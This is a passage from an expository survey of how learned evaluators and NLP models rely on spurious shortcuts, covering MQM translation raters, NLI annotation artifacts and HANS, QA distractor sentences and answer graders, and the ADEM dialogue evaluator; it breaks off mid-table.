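An implicit standard can be as narrow as one person's decisions about a few sentences. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluator that makes use of this, called the Specialist. It prompts a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to mark errors in a translation as an MQM rater would. For each new translation, the prompt includes past human ratings of other systems' translations of the same source sentence. In most of the paper's WMT data, one person had rated every translation of a given sentence, so the examples usually came from the rater whose marks served as the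 correct answer.

The comparison measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of the evaluator's marked text that the rater also marked with the share of the rater's marked text that the evaluator found. On the 2023 WMT data, the Specialist scored 51.6, 54% higher than XCOMET's 33.5. On the 2024 data, it scored 35.6, 119% higher than XCOMET's 16.2.

Changing the examples in the prompt shows where the gain comes from. These are the 2023 results, always measured against the official ratings:

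| What the researchers compared with the official ratings | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist: same sentence, same rater | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Same sentence, different rater | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Different sentence, same rater | 22.9 | 31.3 |
| Examples shuffled across the test set | 31.5 | 37.8 |
| XCOMET | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| A second round of human ratings | 34.9 | 38.7 |

With another rater's examples, the Specialist did about as well as the version with shuffled examples, and slightly worse than XCOMET on English–German. Examples from the right rater but for a different sentence did not help either. The Specialist therefore needed the right rater's decisions about the same sentence, not just evidence of that rater's general taste.

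The Specialist agreed with the official rater much more closely than a second professional did, probably because the Specialist had learned which errors this rater tended to mark. Better judgement of translation quality can't easily explain the difference, unless the second professional was worse at the job.

Finkelstein and colleagues checked whether the method works more generally:

- It gave similar gains with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
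- It beat the shuffled version on every Chinese–English system and on all but the worst English–German one.
- A program that only copied errors from the examples scored 27.6 on English–German, far below the Specialist's 45.7.
- It also improved the prediction of overall scores, without error marks.

These checks rule out simple copying and dependence on one language model. But they all kept the same setup, with past ratings of the sentences being tested. The gain was smaller for English–Spanish, where different people could rate translations of the same sentence. On MT-Bench, a set of rated chatbot conversations which also had no fixed rater, the Specialist did not significantly beat the shuffled version.

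Finkelstein and colleagues (ICML 2025) designed their evaluator for existing test sets, not for new texts. Developers tend to reuse the same few test sets, so imitating one careful rater on them can save a lot of work. But the evaluator can also imitate that rater's oversights. When the prompt combined the marks of two other raters, the evaluator found more of the errors that the official rater had marked, but it also marked more text that the official rater had left alone. The researchers suspect that many of these extra marks were real errors that the official rater had missed.

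### When the feature is what people want

Zamaraeva and colleagues note that a more literal translation may suit viewers who know the source culture well, and someone who wants a thorough answer may reasonably prefer a longer one. For these people, closeness to the source or length is a real criterion. An evaluator that rewards it is wrong only when a developer uses the evaluator for people with a different standard.

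The formal definition allows for this because the human ratings it uses depend on who the raters are. If the raters value literal wording for its own sake, closeness will still correlate with their ratings in a test set that separates closeness from other qualities. Closeness then isn't spurious for them, though it may be for other raters.

Some disagreements about the Soviet comedies fit this description. In one film, a character invites a new acquaintance to visit him in Kolyma, a region known for its labour camps. Opus 5.5 changed Kolyma to Siberia, and the human evaluator accepted this because foreign viewers would understand it better. Sonnet preferred Kolyma because Siberia is a vaguer reference to the camps. Both choices are defensible, and more ratings wouldn't show which is better until someone decided which viewers the translation was for.

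The objection explains the other cases less well. If the text says that a person is a woman, a masculine form is wrong under any ordinary standard of translation. XCOMET learned partly from MQM ratings, and MQM counts a literal translation of an idiom as an error. XCOMET's preference for literal idioms therefore conflicts with its raters' guideline. And a rater who overlooks an error hasn't expressed a preference for it.

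A developer can tell a criterion from a spurious correlate by showing raters pairs of outputs that differ in the feature but are otherwise equally good. Suppose the feature is a translation's closeness to the original. If raters consistently prefer the closer translation, closeness is one of their criteria. If they have no preference, closeness predicted their earlier ratings only because it accompanied something else they valued. In the two-feature example, raters who cared only about Q would have no preference, even though an evaluator trained on their ratings of news would give closeness a weight of 0.37.

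Penalising literal translation everywhere would be a mistake. In one of the comedies, Ivan the Terrible dismisses a woman with the line "Leave me, old woman, I am in sorrow." The approved translation is nearly word for word, because the joke depends on his archaic, royal manner in a modern setting. A language-model judge given the whole film marked this translation as a major error for being too literal.

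## What did natural language inference datasets reveal?

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). The answer should depend on both sentences. In 2018, researchers found that models could often choose the right label after reading only the hypothesis, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had unintentionally left clues, called annotation artifacts, in their wording.

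### How the writing task leaves clues

Two of the best-known NLI datasets are the Stanford corpus (SNLI), with about 550,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. For both, crowd workers read a premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an SNLI example whose caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, a worker wrote that there are "at least three people" on the dock, which is true because it is vaguer than the caption. For neutral, the worker added that the woman is selling the sticks for a purpose, "to help provide for her family". For contradiction, the worker used a negation, writing that she is "not taking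 money for any of her sticks".

Many workers used these quick methods. In SNLI, general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, "because" and words like "tall" and "sad" with neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" with contradiction. Some clues are odder. For example, *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions.

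The instructions probably contributed. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and a neutral hypothesis in which puppies run "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this sample led workers to write "animal" and "outdoors" so often.

A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label. Half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI have nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

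The fault is in the dataset as a whole, where some words appear far more often with one label than with the others. Each example can still be labeled correctly, since a sentence containing "nobody" may in fact contradict its premise.

### Guessing the label without the premise

To measure how well the clues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its only inputs were the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would have given 34.3%, and 53.9% on MultiNLI, against 35.4%. When the MultiNLI test sentences came from genres missing from the training data, its accuracy was still 52.3%, so most of the clues did not depend on the genre.

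They then split each test set into an "easy" subset, which this classifier had labelled correctly, and a "hard" subset, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard one. On MultiNLI it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy subset and 64.1% on the hard one.

The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap may overstate this reliance, because some hard examples could be difficult for other reasons, such as debatable labels. The full model also clearly used the premise, since the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard subset by definition.

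Pretrained models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, and it scored 91.7% overall and 82.7% on the same hard subset. It scored 75.8% on a stricter subset they built, in which every phrase that usually reveals the label pointed to the wrong one. One example says that a gentleman "with no chest hair" wrangles his way through a toilet seat. This follows from a premise about a bare-chested man, but "no" usually signals contradiction and "his way" usually signals neutral.

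Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural model on ten datasets using only the hypothesis. On six of them, it did better than always choosing the most common label.

| Dataset | Sentence pairs | How the dataset was made | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | Workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
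| MultiNLI | 425,000 | Workers wrote a hypothesis for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | Converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Converted from another task | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | People judged ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | People judged ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | 10,000 | People judged ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
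| MPE | 10,000 | People judged ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | People judged ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | Converted from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model beat the best published SPR result for models given both sentences. Some of that success may come from ordinary knowledge of the world. For example, one SPR hypothesis is that a judge was aware of a dismissal, which is likely to be true whatever the premise.

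The model succeeded only on the six largest datasets. The four smallest may have had too few examples for it to learn their clues. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) give evidence of this for SICK in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They trained hypothesis-only classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, measuring AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A classifier trained on SNLI scored 0.63 on SICK, so SICK does contain usable clues.

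The same classifier scored 0.51 on JOCI, about chance, and one trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46, slightly below chance. The wording that predicts labels in MultiNLI is therefore useless or misleading in JOCI, which makes it a spurious correlate in the sense used here. MultiNLI's own test set can't show this, because workers wrote its hypotheses under the same instructions as those in the training set.

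### Three grammatical shortcuts

Some shortcuts use both sentences but ignore how the words fit together. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested three of them with HANS, a dataset of 30,000 sentence pairs they generated from templates. For every pair, one of the shortcuts predicts entailment, but this is correct only half the time. The table gives an example of each shortcut failing and the accuracy of BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

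| Shortcut | Example where it fails | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
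| Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would have scored 50% in every cell. The other three models scored no higher than 11% on any type of pair where the shortcut was wrong. BERT answered "entailment" to almost every pair in HANS, where the words always overlap, but its 84% accuracy on MultiNLI's own test set shows that it did not do so on all data.

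Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% accuracy, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The difficulty people had with HANS therefore doesn't explain why BERT's errors were so one-sided.

Training on MultiNLI did little to discourage the shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care". A model can handle these with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut. That leaves 128 clear counterexamples among 392,702 training pairs.

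BERT was capable of doing better on HANS. Earlier work had shown that it could tell subjects from objects, yet it got 0% on pairs that swapped them, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%.

Some of that improvement came from learning the templates. In another experiment, the researchers left passive sentences that entail their hypothesis out of the added examples but kept those that don't. BERT then scored 0% on the kind they had left out, probably because it had replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means no entailment.

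### When language models write the hypotheses

Language models can now write hypotheses in place of crowd workers, but their hypotheses contain similar clues to the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and about a third of its training premises. A BERT classifier trained only on each model's hypotheses reached 96% accuracy for GPT-4, 91% for Llama 2 and 86% for Mistral, compared with 72% for the human-written hypotheses.

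More than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 45,000 contradictions contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". Its hypotheses also exaggerated patterns found in human-written ones, since a classifier trained on human hypotheses was 88% accurate on GPT-4's and 72% accurate on new human ones. Checking the labels would not have revealed these problems, because in a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's.

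All three of these models date from 2023. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset covering Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29%, where random guessing would get about 33%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything also gets a low F1 score. A classifier trained on the dataset's hypotheses might still predict the labels better than chance.

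### How newer models do

Older models like BERT still fail HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) used standard fine-tuning on BERT and got average accuracies of 10%, 1% and 5% on the pairs where the three shortcuts give the wrong answer. The 10% average had a standard deviation of 10 points across three random seeds, so identically trained models again differed in how much they relied on a shortcut.

Large language models not fine-tuned on NLI do better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) compared GPT-4o, prompted without examples, with a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. GPT-4o led by 7 points on MultiNLI (91% to 84%) and by 30 points on HANS (82% to 52%), which was designed to expose shortcuts. The comparison can't show whether this advantage comes from GPT-4o's size, its pretraining or the absence of fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

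Researchers can no longer learn much about the best models from MultiNLI. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, examined 40 pairs where Llama 3.1 405B's label differed from the official one, and found all of them at least somewhat ambiguous. For one pair, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's label. A single official label hides this kind of disagreement, as an averaged rating does.

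Newer models can still use the old clues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from NLI examples and tested eight language models on what was left. OLMo 3 32B normally scored 89% on MultiNLI. Without nouns it kept 70% of its lead over guessing, which works out to about 72% accuracy. On ANLI, for which workers were asked to write hypotheses that would fool strong models, it kept only 19% of its lead. Every other model showed a similar contrast except Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, although it was tested on fewer examples.

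The models might have memorized MultiNLI during training, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for most of these examples, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MultiNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on those written to avoid the clues (37–57%).

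The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed clue words such as "not" and "never". All seven models they tested this way now scored higher on the cue-free examples (62–74%) than on the MultiNLI-style ones (42–59%), reversing the earlier order. Neither memorization nor one set being easier overall can explain these results. However, the two sets also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and a single volunteer checked most of the examples.

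When given intact sentences, the models were right on 93–98% of the cue-free examples and 98–100% of the MultiNLI-style ones. They can do the task without the cues, but use them when the information they need has been removed. A high score on incomplete text therefore shows that a dataset contains cues, but doesn't show that a model depends on them when it has the full text.

### What carries over to evaluators

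SNLI has about 18 times as many examples as the average language pair in the WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020. Its size did not prevent the artifacts, because they are systematic correlations rather than chance ones.

The NLI results apply to evaluators mostly by analogy, since an NLI label records how two sentences relate rather than how good either one is. SNLI's workers also wrote sentences to fit a given label, whereas raters score finished text. The five datasets of ready-made pairs that Poliak and colleagues tested are closer to ratings in this respect, and the hypothesis-only model gained at most 6.5 points on them, far less than on SNLI. Sets of ratings therefore probably don't all have clues as strong as SNLI's. However, SPR also had strong clues, even though nobody wrote its hypotheses to fit a label.

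HANS is a closer parallel to learned evaluators, because its lesson doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Counterexamples to a shortcut can be as rare in a set of ratings as they were in MultiNLI.

The results apply directly when the evaluator is an entailment model, as with the summary checkers FactCC and DAE. Summaries reuse many of the article's words, so an evaluator that relies on lexical overlap will accept a summary that says a doctor paid an actor when the article says the actor paid the doctor. Related fact-checking data also contains clues to the label. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that saw only the claims in FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence, could compete with models that also saw the evidence.

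## What did question answering datasets reveal?

Models that answer questions about a text learned shortcuts much like those of the hypothesis-only models in natural language inference. Some learned evaluators in question answering, which grade a model's answer against a reference answer, also rely on shortcuts.

In extractive question answering, a model reads a passage and a question and copies its answer from the passage. The best-known dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), with 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Its usual score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give an example about the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain"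 and the model answers "rain", which means nearly the opposite. The answer still scores 0.67, because its only word is in the reference and it contains half of the reference's words.

### Distracting sentences

By 2017, the best SQuAD model had an F1 of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether such models did much more than look for words from the question. Their main method, AddSent, adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works like this:

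1. A program swaps nouns and adjectives for their antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers fix the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

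The workers produced up to five versions of each sentence, and AddSent uses the one that produces the model's worst answer. AddOneSent picks a version at random. AddAny ignores grammar and searches for the ten words that most mislead a particular model, while AddCommon does the same without deliberately using words from the question. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Test | Sixteen models | Four models | People |
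|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75% | 76% | 93% |
| AddSent | 36% | 31% | 80% |
| AddOneSent | 47% | 43% | 89% |
| AddAny | not tested | 7% | not tested |
| AddCommon | not tested | 46% | not tested |

People's scores fell by 13 points on AddSent, but most of that fall probably came from counting the worst of up to five results, which picks out mistakes people would make anyway. When a single added sentence was chosen at random, their scores fell by only 3.4 points. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found only one that could pass as an answer to the question.

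The errors suggest that the models were matching words. When AddSent turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 97% of the time, compared with 27% for people. Models also did better on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word, and in a short question that can leave the added sentence with little in common with the question.

The 7% for AddAny is a worst case. The word sequences that cut one model's F1 to 2.7% left two models of a different design at around 50%, and ordinary text would rarely contain such sequences.

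Retraining helped mainly against distracting sentences like those in the training data. When Jia and Liang added unedited distracting sentences to the training data of one model, BiDAF, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, with almost no loss on the original paragraphs. But when they changed the fake answers and moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored 39.2%, barely above the 34.3% of a model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, much as BERT learned a new rule about passive sentences from HANS-like examples.

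A later version of the dataset, SQuAD 2.0, includes over 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowd workers wrote to resemble answerable ones, according to *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (2025). A model that always returns the closest match to the question gets all of these wrong.

### Answering from half of the input

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on five datasets after making either the question or the passage useless. They did this by assigning questions at random, or by replacing the passage with random words and scattering the possible answers among them. The table gives some of their results, as F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the others.

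| Dataset | Both inputs | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a book and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. A model can often guess a missing preposition from the words around it, without the story. Who-did-What asks for a person's name missing from a news report, and gives another report of the same events as the passage. There are 3.5 candidates on average, so random guessing would be right about 29% of the time, but a model given only the passage was right 52% of the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorise facts about particular people. The CNN dataset prevents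 this by replacing names with anonymous labels, and models given only part of the input did much worse there.

SQuAD does best in this comparison, even though Jia and Liang's models had learned to match words on it. Matching words requires both the question and the passage, so a baseline given only one of them can't reveal the problem. SQuAD's format also makes the question-only task nearly impossible, because the model has to select the answer's exact position in a jumble of words.

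A model can also score well on partial input by using real knowledge. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that systems with little or no access to the passage did significantly better than chance, which they link to knowledge of the world. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect what a model knows without showing that it can read.

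### Answers repeated from training

In open-domain question answering, the model gets a question without a passage and either searches a large collection of text or relies on what it learned in training. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 58% to 72% of the test answers in three popular datasets also appeared as answers in the training data. They checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset by hand and found that 28% to 34% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Most were near-copies, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

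Here is how often three models gave exactly the right answer on one of the datasets, Natural Questions:

| Model | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| BART, which uses no documents | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

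BART did no better than a program that copies answers, although its overall score suggests that it can answer a quarter of new questions. Memory probably doesn't explain all of the gap between the columns, because the questions with new answers may also be harder. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to be in the training data.

The same kind of overlap can inflate an answer grader's score if its test ratings are for passages it saw in training. For the two graders described next, the training and test ratings come from different passages or documents, which avoids this problem.

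### Learned graders of answers

*MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) collected human ratings of about 40,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions came from six datasets, covering film scripts, children's stories, blogs and Wikipedia. The paper used the ratings to train LERC, a BERT model that predicts the rating from the passage, question, reference answer and candidate answer.

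To see how LERC would do on an unfamiliar dataset, they trained it on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each one. Its average Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.75. METEOR, the best of the word-overlap scores, reached 0.62, and a BERT model trained to judge sentence similarity reached 0.68. Adding ratings from the target dataset helped every time, but by very different amounts, as these validation results show:

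| Target dataset | Trained on the other five | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| DROP | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SocialIQA | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Quoref | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| MCScript | 0.67 | 0.82 |

LERC seems to make little use of the passage or the question. Chen and colleagues compared versions with different inputs, skipping the usual pretraining on multiple-choice questions. A version given only the reference and the candidate answer correlated with the ratings at 0.74, while one also given the passage and question reached 0.73. The researchers suggest that few of the rated answers required the passage. When an answer does require it, LERC can fail badly. One question asks whom some children rescue from a trap. The reference is "Pablo", whom the passage describes as a gypsy boy. Raters gave the answer "A gypsy kid" 4.6, but LERC gave it 1.0.

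LERC does more than count shared words, though. Chen and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of answers in which one answer was better but both had about the same number of words in common with the reference. For example, if Taylor has just promoted Kendall, "Taylor appreciates Kendall" describes Taylor better than "Kendall appreciates Taylor". LERC scored the better answer higher in 80% of pairs, while BLEU did so in 54%, which is close to chance.

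The evaluator's worst mistakes suggest that it relies on a looser kind of resemblance. It gave 5.0 to "19" when the right answer was "18", and 4.3 to "kind" when the right answer was "mean". But it gave only 1.1 to "She was an escort" when the reference was "Prostitution". The researchers picked these examples from its largest disagreements with people or with BLEU, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

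Bulian and colleagues asked raters a narrower question, whether an answer could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading. They collected over 23,000 ratings of answers to SQuAD questions, excluding exact matches, and the raters accepted 55% of the answers. BEM, a BERT model trained on the ratings, agreed with people on 89.7% of test answers. It also gained little from having the question as input. In one comparison, its accuracy was 89.3% with only the two answers and 90.7% with the question as well.

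LERC had clearly beaten word overlap on MOCHA but lost to it on these SQuAD data. When each method used its own best cut-off for accepting an answer, LERC's accuracy was 80.7% and plain F1's was 82.9%. One likely reason is that SQuAD answers come straight from the passage, so a correct answer tends to share words with the reference. Quoref's answers also come straight from the passage, and there LERC's lead over METEOR was only 0.74 to 0.72.

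BEM was also fairly accurate on another dataset, where it agreed with the researchers' own grades on 87% of 300 answers from an open-domain system. But that system also copied its answers from text. A language model that writes its own answers can add an invented middle name or an overly precise date, and in a small experiment BEM generally accepted such answers. Bulian and colleagues attribute this to training only on extracted answers. Extra detail in those answers comes from the passage, so BEM had little chance to learn that extra detail can be false.

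Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) report in *CFMatch* that existing scores often differ from human judgments of the wordier answers that large language models give. As an alternative, they trained a classifier smaller than one megabyte to judge answers by rules from professional quiz contests.

### Current models and graders

Distracting text still misleads language models. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 35% to 23% when the retrieved documents included conflicting passages, and to 25% with adversarial ones. A passage that conflicts with the evidence could mislead a careful person too, so this doesn't show that current models would be misled by Jia and Liang's sentences.

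*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models can still do surprisingly well on modern benchmarks when they see only the answer choices. They sometimes use a shallow cue, such as one choice that doesn't fit with the others, but they also sometimes infer the missing question and answer it, which takes real ability.

Most graders are now prompted language models, which usually recognise reworded answers. In a small check in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), one such grader was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones. Small models still have some of LERC's difficulty with rewording. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared graders with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and found that the smaller one more often rejected rewordings that were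 less obvious, though their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average.

Language-model graders can also go wrong by paying too little attention to the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones of the same type and told 13 models to grade against the reference they received. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Each reference came with one answer that matched it and one that didn't, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50%. The graders mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

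The grader's own knowledge seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues chose references that agreed with that knowledge, the loss almost disappeared. In an ordinary test set, the reference and the grader's knowledge usually agree, so high accuracy can't show which one the grader is using.

GPT-5 did much better, losing only 2.3 points on the same questions. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points, but a version of it that reasons before answering lost 14. Reasoning doesn't always reduce the loss, though. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss from 49 points to 66. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.

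A grader that overrules the reference answer can be right, since references can be out of date or incomplete. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses a majority vote of three graders from different companies. It reports that, during development, many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from the list of accepted answers. A grader that followed the list strictly would have marked those answers wrong.

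## What did evaluators of dialogue and summaries rely on?

Good replies in a conversation vary much more than correct answers to a question. If someone suggests seeing a movie, "Nah, let's do something active" and "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" are both sensible but share no words. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* to explain why BLEU is a poor measure of dialogue quality. They instead trained an evaluator, ADEM, on human ratings, and other researchers later built evaluators for both dialogue and summaries. Several of these evaluators correlated more closely with a simple feature, such as length or the amount of copied text, than with the human ratings.

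### ADEM and the length of replies

ADEM predates BERT and is now mainly of historical interest. To train and test it, Lowe and colleagues took 1,026 conversations from Twitter and collected four replies to each. TF-IDF and the Dual Encoder each picked an existing tweet, while a neural network called HRED and a person each wrote a reply. Crowd workers rated the 4,104 replies from 1 to 5, with only one rating per reply so that the budget would cover as many replies as possible. The researchers used 2,872 ratings for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

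ADEM computes its score as

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

Here c stands for the conversation so far, r for a reference reply and r̂ for the reply being scored. Each is a list of 50 numbers computed by a separately trained dialogue model. The term cᵀM r̂ measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and rᵀN r̂ measures how well it matches the reference. M and N are tables of weights, and the constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5. Training on the ratings adjusts only M and N, to reduce the squared difference between score and rating. M and N contain 5,000 weights in total, more than the number of training ratings, though a penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

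On the test replies, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for a common version of BLEU. ADEM reached 0.40 with about half of the training ratings, so more ratings of the same kind would probably have helped only a little.

Lowe and colleagues knew that length was a possible shortcut. Raters tended to prefer short replies, which are often generic enough to suit many conversations. The paper reports a correlation of 0.27 between length and rating, presumably without the minus sign because it shows only the strength. No word-overlap score had a correlation with the ratings above 0.15 on the same replies.

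To stop ADEM from using length, the researchers grouped the training replies by length and rating, then repeated replies from the scarcer groups. Suppose short replies make up 60% of those rated 5 but 30% of those rated 1. Repeating long replies rated 5 and short replies rated 1 can bring both shares to 50%, so that length no longer predicts the rating.

Resampling by length may not have worked completely. In a small random sample of its errors, ADEM gave high scores to two irrelevant replies, and Lowe and colleagues suspect that it did so because the replies were short. Resampling also can't stop ADEM from rewarding generic replies of any length. Raters like generic replies, so an evaluator that predicts their ratings accurately will score those replies highly too.

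The paper's appendix describes a cruder spurious correlate in an older dialogue dataset. Each line began with a speaker marker left over from an earlier processing step, and word-overlap scores counted these markers as matching words. After Lowe and colleagues removed the markers, BLEU no longer correlated significantly with the ratings.

### Replies from an unfamiliar system

People would mostly use ADEM on chatbots that didn't exist when its ratings were collected. To simulate this, Lowe and colleagues removed one source of replies from the training data, retrained ADEM and tested it on that source. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

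| Source left out of training | Whole test set | Replies from that source |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.406 | 0.186 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.364 | 0.026 |
| HRED | 0.393 | 0.151 |
| People | 0.292 | 0.216 |
| Average | 0.364 | 0.145 |

Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM generalises to every source except the Dual Encoder. That conclusion is generous, because each source contributed only 154 test replies and the result for HRED was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

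The drop from 0.364 to 0.145 may also have more than one cause. Raters gave low scores to the two retrieval programs, higher scores to HRED and the highest to people. An evaluator that distinguishes these sources can therefore correlate with the ratings on the whole test set, even if it can't distinguish good replies from bad ones by the same source. This doesn't help when all the replies come from one source. A fairer baseline would be ADEM's correlation on a single source's replies when its training data included that source.

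### Scrambled replies

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested ADEM on replies that no person would rate highly. They made these by altering real replies from Twitter conversations, which human raters had scored at least 4 out of 5 on average.

| Reply | Mean ADEM score | Correlation with the real reply's score | Share scored above the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 2.75 | – | – |
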